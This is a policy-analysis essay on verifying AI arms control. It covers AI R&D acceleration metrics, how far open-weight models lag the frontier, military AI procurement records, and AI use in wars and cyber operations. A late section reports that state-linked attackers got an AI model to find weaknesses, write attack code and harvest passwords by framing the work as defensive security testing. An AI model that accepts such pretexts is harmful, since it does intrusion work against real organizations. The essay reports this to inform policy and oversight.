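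Asking the researchers doesn't settle the matter. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole would not move 12 times faster. Suppose AI speeds up 60 percent of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest alone. The whole then takes

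$$0.4+\frac{0.6}{12}=0.45$$

of the original time, a speed-up of 2.2. METR had criticized such surveys before. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's risk report of February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey.

Automation metrics could be a good leading indicator for someone inside the company but are a poor one for anyone outside. Between the spring and October 2026, Anthropic had trained three of the models behind the estimate without releasing them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, Zvi says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. A foreign government without spies in the company would have had only those public models to judge from.

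Company reports are an imperfect substitute even when their writers are honest. After seeing the private data, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But it said the public report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

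METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

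Coe and Vaynman's trade-off arises here between a company and the public, even without a rival army. The evidence that best shows how fast a developer is progressing also reveals its methods. METR had access because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic had final say over what was published. A Chinese inspector would ask for the same data, and the US government would have a stronger reason to refuse than Anthropic has. The inspector could instead ask for a few agreed figures, such as the growth rate of an index, without the explanation behind them. But the result for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, so a rival given only one number would have little reason to believe it.

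## Measuring how fast capabilities spread

Tests show what the best models can do now, but planners also need to know how soon others will have models as good. How fast capabilities spread affects how many parties an agreement needs to include and how long a restriction would remain effective. If a few companies agree to withhold a dangerous ability, and six months later anyone can download a model that has it, the agreement has delayed public access by six months.

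Which states need to join an agreement depends on what it limits. A limit on training might need only a handful of parties, because few countries have companies that could train a leading model. But nearly every state can download a model, so a limit on military use might need almost all of them to join.

### Calculating a lag

The usual measure of spread is the lag, the number of months between a capability's first appearance and the first time a follower matches it. The follower can be an open-weight model, a foreign one or a cheaper one. Most published lags are for open-weight models, because their release makes a capability available to everyone. The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so commentators often treat these figures as China's lag, although the figures leave out unreleased Chinese models.

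For models scored on an index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, defines the lag as

$$\text{lag}=D-T,$$

where *D* is the follower's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on November 18, 2025 and scored 153.5. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

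A small change in the score could change this result a lot. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.7 points lower, the match would have been OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the lag would have been 8.4 months. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The same rule gives a lag of 5.7 months for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January. Epoch's own average since January is four months, so Epoch must be using a different matching rule or including other models.

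Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that much progress, which suggests a lead about twice as long as a four-month lag does. The two measures can differ because the lag depends on when the leaders passed the follower's current level, while the gap in points depends on how far they have advanced since then.

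### The published lags

In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre cited 14 months as the time it took for somebody to release an open equivalent of GPT-3, and 15 months for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 was released four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. CNAS describes R1's performance as about the same as o1's, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* concludes that R1 did not catch up.

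Recent estimates use larger sets of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates for general and specialized skills. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate that Mozilla made using METR's time horizons. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, advocates for open models. The US government's CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Their results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the most recent cyber estimate, for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

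| Published | Open-weight models | Tested on | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Average of leaders | Capabilities index | 3 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | Average of leaders | Capabilities index | 4 | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | US government tests, all fields | 6 | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | US government tests, cyber only | 4 | CAISI |
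| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK government tests, cyber only | 4–7 | AISI |
| September 2026 | Leaders | METR time horizons | 4.4 | Tom's Hardware |
| September 2026 | Leaders | Furniture assembly from photographs | 7 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 | Barry |

The British range of 4 to 7 months combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks. On the long attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on the attack must therefore be longer than seven months, outside the published range. AISI considers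 the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are more like a real operation than the short tasks are.

### Why the figures are not like for like

Open models tend to do better on tests whose questions are public. In Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment estimates that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He thinks the developers may be unintentionally teaching to the test. CAISI similarly found that GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a public programming test and 36 points behind on one that CAISI wrote and kept private. Part of that difference may be because both models scored closer to the maximum on the public test.

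The lag also depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on a popular coding leaderboard in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. That same month, the British and American governments published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall on cyber capabilities, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

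Even within hacking, results vary by task. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the developer's own figures. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent scored by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, well below Mythos 5's 78.0 percent. A planner worried about attacks should give more weight to the second test.

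The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. A closed model may exist for months before its developer releases it, so counting from release makes the leaders' advantage look shorter than it is. A developer can also announce an open-weight model before anyone can download it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

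Past lags between closed and open models are hard to recalculate on a modern scale. yaroslavvb warns that models from 2023 all score so low on today's difficult tests that their order is partly noise. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares open and closed models era by era.

These problems make it hard to establish a trend. One executive told NDTV that the gap "is collapsing exponentially" and that what took ten months now takes four, but those figures are the top of the British institute's 6-to-10-month range for 2025 and the bottom of its range for 2026. The midpoints fell much less, from 8 months to 5.5. Mozilla calculates that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in roughly a year. But the average gap on Epoch's general index rose from 7 points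 to 8 between October 2025 and May 2026. The lag is clearly shorter than it was for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the evidence doesn't show that it has kept shrinking since 2025.

A lag also can't be measured until somebody catches up. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. This new test could provide a cleaner measurement if AISI runs it on each new open-weight model, because the first success would show the lag on one fixed task with the same testers. For a fair comparison, AISI would have to keep the router misconfiguration that gave the first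 models an easier start.

### The price and the hardware

Analysts can also track the lowest price at which any model performs a fixed task. The attempts that fail have to count, so

$$\text{cost per success}=\frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}.$$

A model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 10 percent of the time costs $30 per success on average, which is more than the $25 per success for a model that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 80 percent of the time.

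AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. These comparisons leave out harder tasks, which the cheaper model may fail, and they use advertised prices, which may reflect a profit margin or a subsidy. They also exclude the attacker's other costs, such as learning about the target.

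Some attacks already cost too little to keep many people out. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Almost any government and many criminals could afford that.

The hardware needed to run a model is a separate barrier. According to Tom's Hardware, the files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes. The software for running it requires at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, and Mozilla recommends 64 or more. If each GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, like the B200, the minimum is 20 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 16 that the proposed ban on superintelligence would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. The cap would therefore make the largest open models harder to run in secret but would have little effect on smaller ones.

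Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the leading models within a year. A capability may therefore reach organizations that can afford a small cluster after about four to seven months, and hobbyists several months later. The first lag is more useful for judging which states have a capability, and the second for judging which small groups do. However, the hardware needed to run one copy of a model is a poor guide to how widely it can be used, because an army may need far more.

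### Downloads, traffic and derivatives

Download counts from websites that host open-weight models are better evidence of a model's popularity than of how many states have it. One download can serve an entire army, while an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times. People also copy files from one another without visiting the site.

Derivative models, which are open models that someone has trained further, are better evidence of skill and purpose. But analysts can count only those that developers publish. A defence ministry that trained one on its own intelligence reports would presumably keep it secret.

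Traffic data show which models people use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, Mozilla found that eight of the top ten models for August 2026 were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Both figures can be right, because they cover different periods and open models are cheaper. Neither figure covers models that people run on their own machines, as a military user would probably want to do.

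### Copying and theft

A developer can shorten its lag by distilling a rival's model. CNAS reports that many people believe DeepSeek-R1 drew on OpenAI's know-how, either through distillation or through informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties. Thezvi writes in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that GLM-5.2 was distilled from Claude. It is hard to say how many months such copying saves, because the same laboratories also make their own improvements.

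The provider of a closed model could count accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions. This count would miss anyone who spread the questions over many accounts and could include innocent heavy users. As with smuggled chips, it would also depend on how hard anyone looked.

Theft of a model's weights can reduce the thief's lag to almost nothing. In 2023 someone leaked Meta's language model LLaMA on the message board 4chan, despite Meta's attempt to limit access. Copying a file as large as Kimi K3's over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three and a half hours. Security staff might notice a transfer of that size, but a thief could make it slowly. The public record contains only thefts that somebody discovered and disclosed, and a state that stole a model for military use would have no reason to publish it. A low count of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that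 theft is rare.

### Whether short lags defeat non-proliferation

Lamberth and Scharre think attempts to "bottle up" AI are unlikely to succeed because the technology is so diffuse. Recent lags support this view, as do tests by the evaluation company Vals, reported in The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An open DeepSeek model averaged 73 percent on two simulated network attacks, compared with 81 percent for Daybreak, OpenAI's best cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. The head of Vals concludes that limiting access to closed models may work less well than their developers expected. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove its safeguards.

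Others argue that a short lead is still useful. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers have equivalent models. CNAS argues that the country with the most compute can still train the best systems, run them at the largest scale and do the experiments that lead to new methods. A group with 20 H100-equivalents could run about 100 copies of a model, by the same calculation that gave 50,000 copies on 10,000 H100-equivalents.

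The two sides are partly concerned with different dangers. If one copy is enough to do serious harm, for example by helping a small group make a pathogen, the compute advantage hardly matters and a six-month lag is little protection. If the danger comes from running tens of thousands of copies at once, most states will lack the hardware long after they have the model. Lamberth and Scharre make a similar distinction. They find chip controls attractive because a violator needs many chips, so some leakage is tolerable, whereas one leaked copy is enough to defeat controls on a trained model.

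Short lags also depend on the choices of a few developers. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. This lowered the model's score on the company's own test from 90.5 to 81.0 percent, which was still higher than its predecessor's. Nobody has independently verified the result, but if it is right, the precaution set the model back by less than one generation. China also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools in October 2026. If most of the best open models continue to come from a few Chinese companies, Beijing and Washington could slow the spread without first persuading every state that might download those models.

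Several kinds of evidence would help settle the dispute. Repeated private tests of particular military skills would show whether lags are shrinking. Comparing models that anyone can query with those that developers restrict would show whether restriction lengthens the lag. If it doesn't, the case for withholding models is much weaker. Researchers could also measure how much defenders get done during the lead, such as the share of vulnerable systems they repair before attackers can use an open model against them. Six months may be plenty of time to update a browser but not to replace control equipment in power stations. Testing the argument about compute would require comparing forces that have the same model but very different numbers of chips.

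### Having a model and using it well

These measures all concern access, not the ability to use a model well. Although GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind, thezvi treats its test scores as a ceiling on its quality and doubts that it is very useful in practice. Cloutier and colleagues say that no one used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite the alarm at its release, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for. Models may therefore match older ones on tests well before they are equally useful.

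A military user also needs secure computers, good data, links to existing equipment, and staff who can tell when the model is wrong, so two states could download the same model on the same day and get very different results. A well-prepared state might also get more from the model than tests of it working alone would suggest. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker, and that human guidance might improve the results. States with experienced hackers could therefore gain the most from an open model, at least at first. Some attackers already use open-source AI agents. Axios reports that researchers at the company Dream found them in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government in August 2026.

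## Observing what armed forces buy and use

An arms control agreement would limit what armed forces field, and a state's access to good models is weak evidence of what its forces field. Many weapons that use AI run models too small for any compute threshold to cover.

Suppose engineers want software that recognizes vehicles in a drone's camera images. Processing one image takes, say, 100 billion operations, and learning from it takes three times as many. If the engineers use a million images and go through the whole set 100 times, training takes

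$$10^{6}\times100\times3\times10^{11}=3\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

One H100 at 40 percent utilization could do that in under a day. The EU's threshold is more than 300,000 times higher, and the lowest threshold in MIRI's proposed ban, 10^22 FLOP, is more than 300 times higher.

The drone also needs little computing power in flight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could find targets by itself, contained a small Nvidia Jetson computer. If each of these computers has a fortieth of the speed of an H100, 40,000 drones together carry 1,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies is 2,800 times larger, so the computing power of a whole drone fleet would be smaller than the estimate's margin of error.

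### What outsiders can see of a weapon's software

A drone that picks its own target can look and behave exactly like one that a pilot steers. If a drone keeps flying towards a tank despite radio jamming, software may be guiding it, or a pilot may be steering it through a fibre-optic cable, as both armies in Ukraine now do. Examiners can tell which from the wreckage, where they will find either a spool of cable or a processor. But a processor shows only that the drone could have run recognition software, not whether a person had chosen the target.

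Inspectors who examined the software would learn only what it did on that day. If a state had 100,000 drones with permitted software, and a technician needed five minutes to load a different version onto each one, a hundred technicians at work around the clock could convert the whole fleet in three and a half days. By contrast, SALT's negotiators had years of warning because a missile silo takes years to build.

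Outsiders therefore rely mostly on indirect evidence. They can look at what armed forces budget for, order and publish, and at what turns up in wars. The September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to hold talks on AI will not change this, because the talks have no verification mechanism (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

### Budgets and the arms race question

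Budgets are the easiest of these to find, and people have used them to argue about whether an AI arms race exists. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, says it does not. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, caused by their rivalry. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25.

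Scharre's best estimate for the United States was $5 billion in AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of over $700 billion. Doubling that spending would have raised the whole budget by only about 0.7 percent, far below Wallace's threshold. Scharre concedes that such estimates are crude, because AI systems are harder to count than ships or missiles.

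Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request included $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. This 240-fold increase was apparently the largest for any defence programme or office that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

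All but $1 billion of the $54.6 billion request, however, depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators were pessimistic about such a bill. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reported that the House Appropriations Committee gave the group $1 billion in its own bill and called the reliance on reconciliation risky. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*, the Pentagon's technology chief said that without the extra money his department could not buy as much or move as fast. A foreign analyst who counted the full request as spending in April could therefore have overestimated spending by a factor of more than fifty.

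The request also doesn't measure spending on AI. The Pentagon's acting comptroller described the $53.6 billion as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (DefenseScoop, 2026), and airframes, engines and supply equipment may account for most of it.

Scharre's conclusion would probably hold even if Congress had granted the full request. The $1.5 trillion total was 42 percent above the previous year's budget, well past Wallace's threshold, but the increase for the autonomous warfare group made up only about an eighth of that growth. Without the reconciliation money, the total would have grown by about 9 percent before inflation. Wallace's test also requires a rival to be doing the same, and China's announced defence budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year. That budget leaves out some military spending, so actual spending may be growing faster.

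Scharre is not very reassured by the absence of an arms race. He worries that states will rush AI into service before testing it, which cannot be seen in a budget. His example is the V-22, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The share of planned tests that a force completes before fielding a system might be a better warning sign than the force's spending, but armed forces seldom publish that figure.

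### What purchase records show about China

Procurement notices are more specific than budgets. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has used them in several studies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In the first, CSET looked at more than 66,000 records from 2020 and examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. About 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. CSET estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American armed forces.

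McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 2,857 notices of contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords to find candidates, then classified each one twice, once by the words in its title and once with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. They accepted the result if the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

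This is a sensible way to sort thousands of documents, but its criteria are broad. The title keywords include "software", "data", "server" and "drone", and the definition covers anything that "may involve" AI, as well as hardware that may make AI possible. If both methods wrongly classified a notice as AI-related, it would normally have been counted without anyone reading it. The count may therefore overstate how many public notices involve AI, but it almost certainly understates the PLA's total AI purchases because it omits classified contracts.

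The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, an average of about $256,000 each. That total is a third of CSET's earlier minimum estimate for a single year. The PLA presumably did not sharply cut its AI spending while its leaders were calling for more, so either the public notices cover a small part of the spending or the earlier minimum was too high.

McFaul and colleagues' counts are more informative about growth, since the same method probably makes similar errors each year. They found 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They report this as a 16 percent increase, but the counts give 20 percent. The value of the notices rose by 12.5 percent. They left out January to April because some notices from those months of 2023 were missing.

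The number of suppliers may be the most useful result for arms control. The contracts went to 1,560 organizations, and nearly three-quarters of the 338 that won at least two were companies that reported no state ownership. A government that promised to stop buying some kind of military AI could cancel its orders, but it would have more trouble stopping that many firms from developing the software for civilian customers and selling it later.

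### Requests, and a comparison with the United States

Award notices contain little information about what a product is for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines the requests that the PLA publishes before it chooses a supplier, and identifies more than 9,000 related to AI in the same two years. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many concerned finding American ships and submarines, and others were for tools to make deepfakes. The PLA also asked for chips from Nvidia and AMD, and models from DeepSeek.

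Most of these projects were small, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so they look like experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons and do not know which projects worked. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not show what share of requests led to a contract, because CSET built the two collections from different kinds of documents and did not match them. The researchers chose not to count requests by military task because many were vague or covered several tasks.

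The requests are no longer available online, and CSET does not cite individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers can't check the findings without asking CSET. The disappearance of the requests also shows how easily researchers could lose this source. The PLA publishes requests to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry, but it could send them privately to approved firms if it decided that secrecy mattered more.

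Comparing two countries is harder still. In another study, CSET compared 300 American military AI contracts with 119 Chinese ones, all from April to November 2020. The two forces seemed to have similar priorities, especially autonomous vehicles and intelligence gathering, and neither had bought much AI for command and control. But the study covered only part of one pandemic year, and the two procurement systems differ greatly. CSET's other study of that year found 343 Chinese contracts, nearly three times as many, so the choice of which contracts to include can easily affect the results more than a real difference between countries does.

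The command result also does not match later evidence. By 2023 and 2024, systems to help commanders make decisions were prominent among the PLA's requests. The PLA may have changed its priorities, or the earlier search may have missed such systems, as CSET thought possible.

American contract data have similar problems. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,319 Defense Department contracts with a potential value of $90.7 billion. Potential value is a ceiling, and across all departments the government had committed only $7.2 billion of a possible $91.8 billion. The contracts cover two and a half years, so the commitments average about $2.9 billion a year, less than the $5 billion Scharre cited for defence AI research alone in 2020. American military AI spending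 surely hasn't fallen since then. The two figures come from different methods, and a keyword search misses any contract whose description says only "computer vision" or "software".

| Source | Period | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first study | 2020 | Chinese equipment contracts | 343 |
| CSET, comparison | April–November 2020 | Chinese and American contracts | 119 and 300 |
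| McFaul and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Chinese award notices | 2,857 |
| Probasco and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Chinese requests | Over 9,000 |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023–March 2026 | American defence contracts | 1,319 |

Each row of the table measures something different. A planner could use a single series to track one country over time, if the researchers kept their keywords and definitions fixed, but couldn't subtract one country's number from another's to measure the gap between them.

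### Papers, patents, doctrine and parades

Research papers sometimes reveal intentions that officials don't announce. CSET's first study noted that some PLA officers had expressed serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons while PLA-affiliated laboratories were working on AI for target recognition and fire control. A large institution can contain both views, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy, but a negotiator who had read only the officers' statements would have been misled.

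Patents are less useful because patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, a long delay in this field, and companies file many patents to impress investors or qualify for subsidies. The most relevant patents may never be published, since China has a separate class of secret defence patents and the United States has roughly 6,000 secrecy orders in force on inventions of all kinds.

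Doctrine helps explain what a force wants AI for. PLA writers describe a progression from mechanized to networked to "intelligentized" forces, and they expect to win by paralysing an enemy's sensors, communications and command systems. Probasco and colleagues found requests that fit this doctrine closely, which makes it a more credible guide to purchases. Doctrine alone would be poor evidence, because every large armed force now writes about AI.

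Parades and exercises let observers see real equipment. The Decoder reports that China's parade in September 2025 included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. Spectators could count and measure the vehicles but could not tell whether they had any software or what it could do. Exercises reveal a little more. If 80 drones fly in formation, an intelligence service might work out from the radio traffic or the number of control stations whether one person is directing them or 80 are. The ratio of vehicles to operators could be a useful indicator of autonomy, though a state could distort it by adding idle operators.

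### What wars reveal

In wartime, armed forces can't hide what they use from the people they use it against. Lonergan mentions AI tools recently displayed in fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. The war in Ukraine has produced the most evidence, because both sides recover wreckage, publish videos and compete for foreign support.

In the most common use there, the pilot picks a target and software steers the drone only for the last few hundred metres, where jamming is strongest. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit, down from nearly seven. The hit rate is one of the most direct measures of military value that planners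 have, and its rise partly explains why neither side would want to give up the technology.

The figures do not come from a controlled comparison. Units may save the better drones for the best crews or for the places with the worst jamming, and manufacturers have an interest in reporting successes. Videos are even less representative, because armies rarely publish their misses. Wreckage overrepresents failures, since a drone that works usually destroys itself.

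Targeting software leaves no wreckage for outsiders to inspect. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers sometimes approved a target in about 20 seconds. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. A photograph of a bombed building could not show which account was correct. Outsiders therefore depend on people who have used such software, and those people may speak publicly only if they disapprove of it.

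### State cyber operations that companies report

AI companies are another source of evidence because they can sometimes observe attackers using their models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers got Claude to find weaknesses, write attack code, collect passwords and sort stolen data by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each intrusion. Few of the intrusions succeeded. Some of the passwords Claude reported didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

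This counts as observed use of AI by a state if Anthropic's attribution is right. It came months before any model completed the British government's simulated 32-step attack on its own. A planner waiting for a model to pass that test would have been late, because human operators could already get useful work from models that would have failed it.

Anthropic had the attackers' instructions to its model, which few intelligence agencies could have obtained. But it published little technical evidence that others could use to check the attribution, and some security researchers complained. The share of work done by AI is also the company's own estimate, and it depends on how one counts, since a thousand automatic scans may matter less than one human decision about which network to enter. Anthropic sells its models for cyber defence, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, although admitting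 that spies had used its product reflected badly on it.

A company also sees only its own customers. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran the commands it got back. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. The attackers used a public hosting service, which left a trace. If they had run the model on their own server, no AI company would have seen anything. Reports of this kind can show that a state has used AI in an attack, but the number of reports will depend on which models attackers choose and how hard companies look, so a fall may mean only that states have moved to open models.

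### Whether adoption matters more than the best model

Both the drones in Ukraine and the spying campaign depended on people who knew how to fit AI into an operation. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, makes a more general argument in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a new kind of warfare depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganize to adopt it. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganize around them, while the Royal Navy long treated carriers as support for its battleships.

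Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The countries that gained most from technologies such as electricity were those that spread them through many industries, which took many ordinary engineers. These countries hadn't always made the breakthroughs themselves. If AI is similar, the state with the best model may gain less than a rival with better-trained staff and cleaner data.

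Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), and the interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared an unprepared armed force to someone who sits down to a feast with his jaw wired shut.

Events in the United States also support this view. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In response, the defence secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively ended its work for the whole federal government, according to Denford and colleagues. A country can therefore have a leading model that its own forces aren't using. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains more generally, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations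 Bill, 2027*, that the armed forces have been slow to bring lessons from modern battlefields into their training and doctrine.

However, capable general models could make it much easier for armed forces to adopt AI. A soldier can instruct a model in ordinary language, and the same model can translate documents, write software and plan deliveries, so a force may not need a separate project for each job. Pruet and colleagues think general models may have the greatest potential to change the security landscape, and see them taking over work that once needed specialized systems. They work for a company that sells such models, but the PLA seems to have a similar hope. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA wants AI to help with decisions partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgment.

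If that hope is right and software can make up for weak officers, Horowitz's organizational barrier is lower than it used to be. But officers who can't judge a battlefield may not be able to judge the software's advice either. Some barriers also have little to do with how capable a model is. For example, many PLA requests exclude companies that have operated for less than three years, which shuts out some of the newest firms.

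Measuring the time from purchase to routine use would help test the two views. If general models speed up adoption, this time should be shorter for them than for older, specialized software, and it should shrink as the models improve. So far, the public evidence mainly covers procurement. The PLA was requesting DeepSeek's models by the end of 2024, which is quick for a company founded only in 2023, but nobody outside the PLA knows how many units went on to use them.

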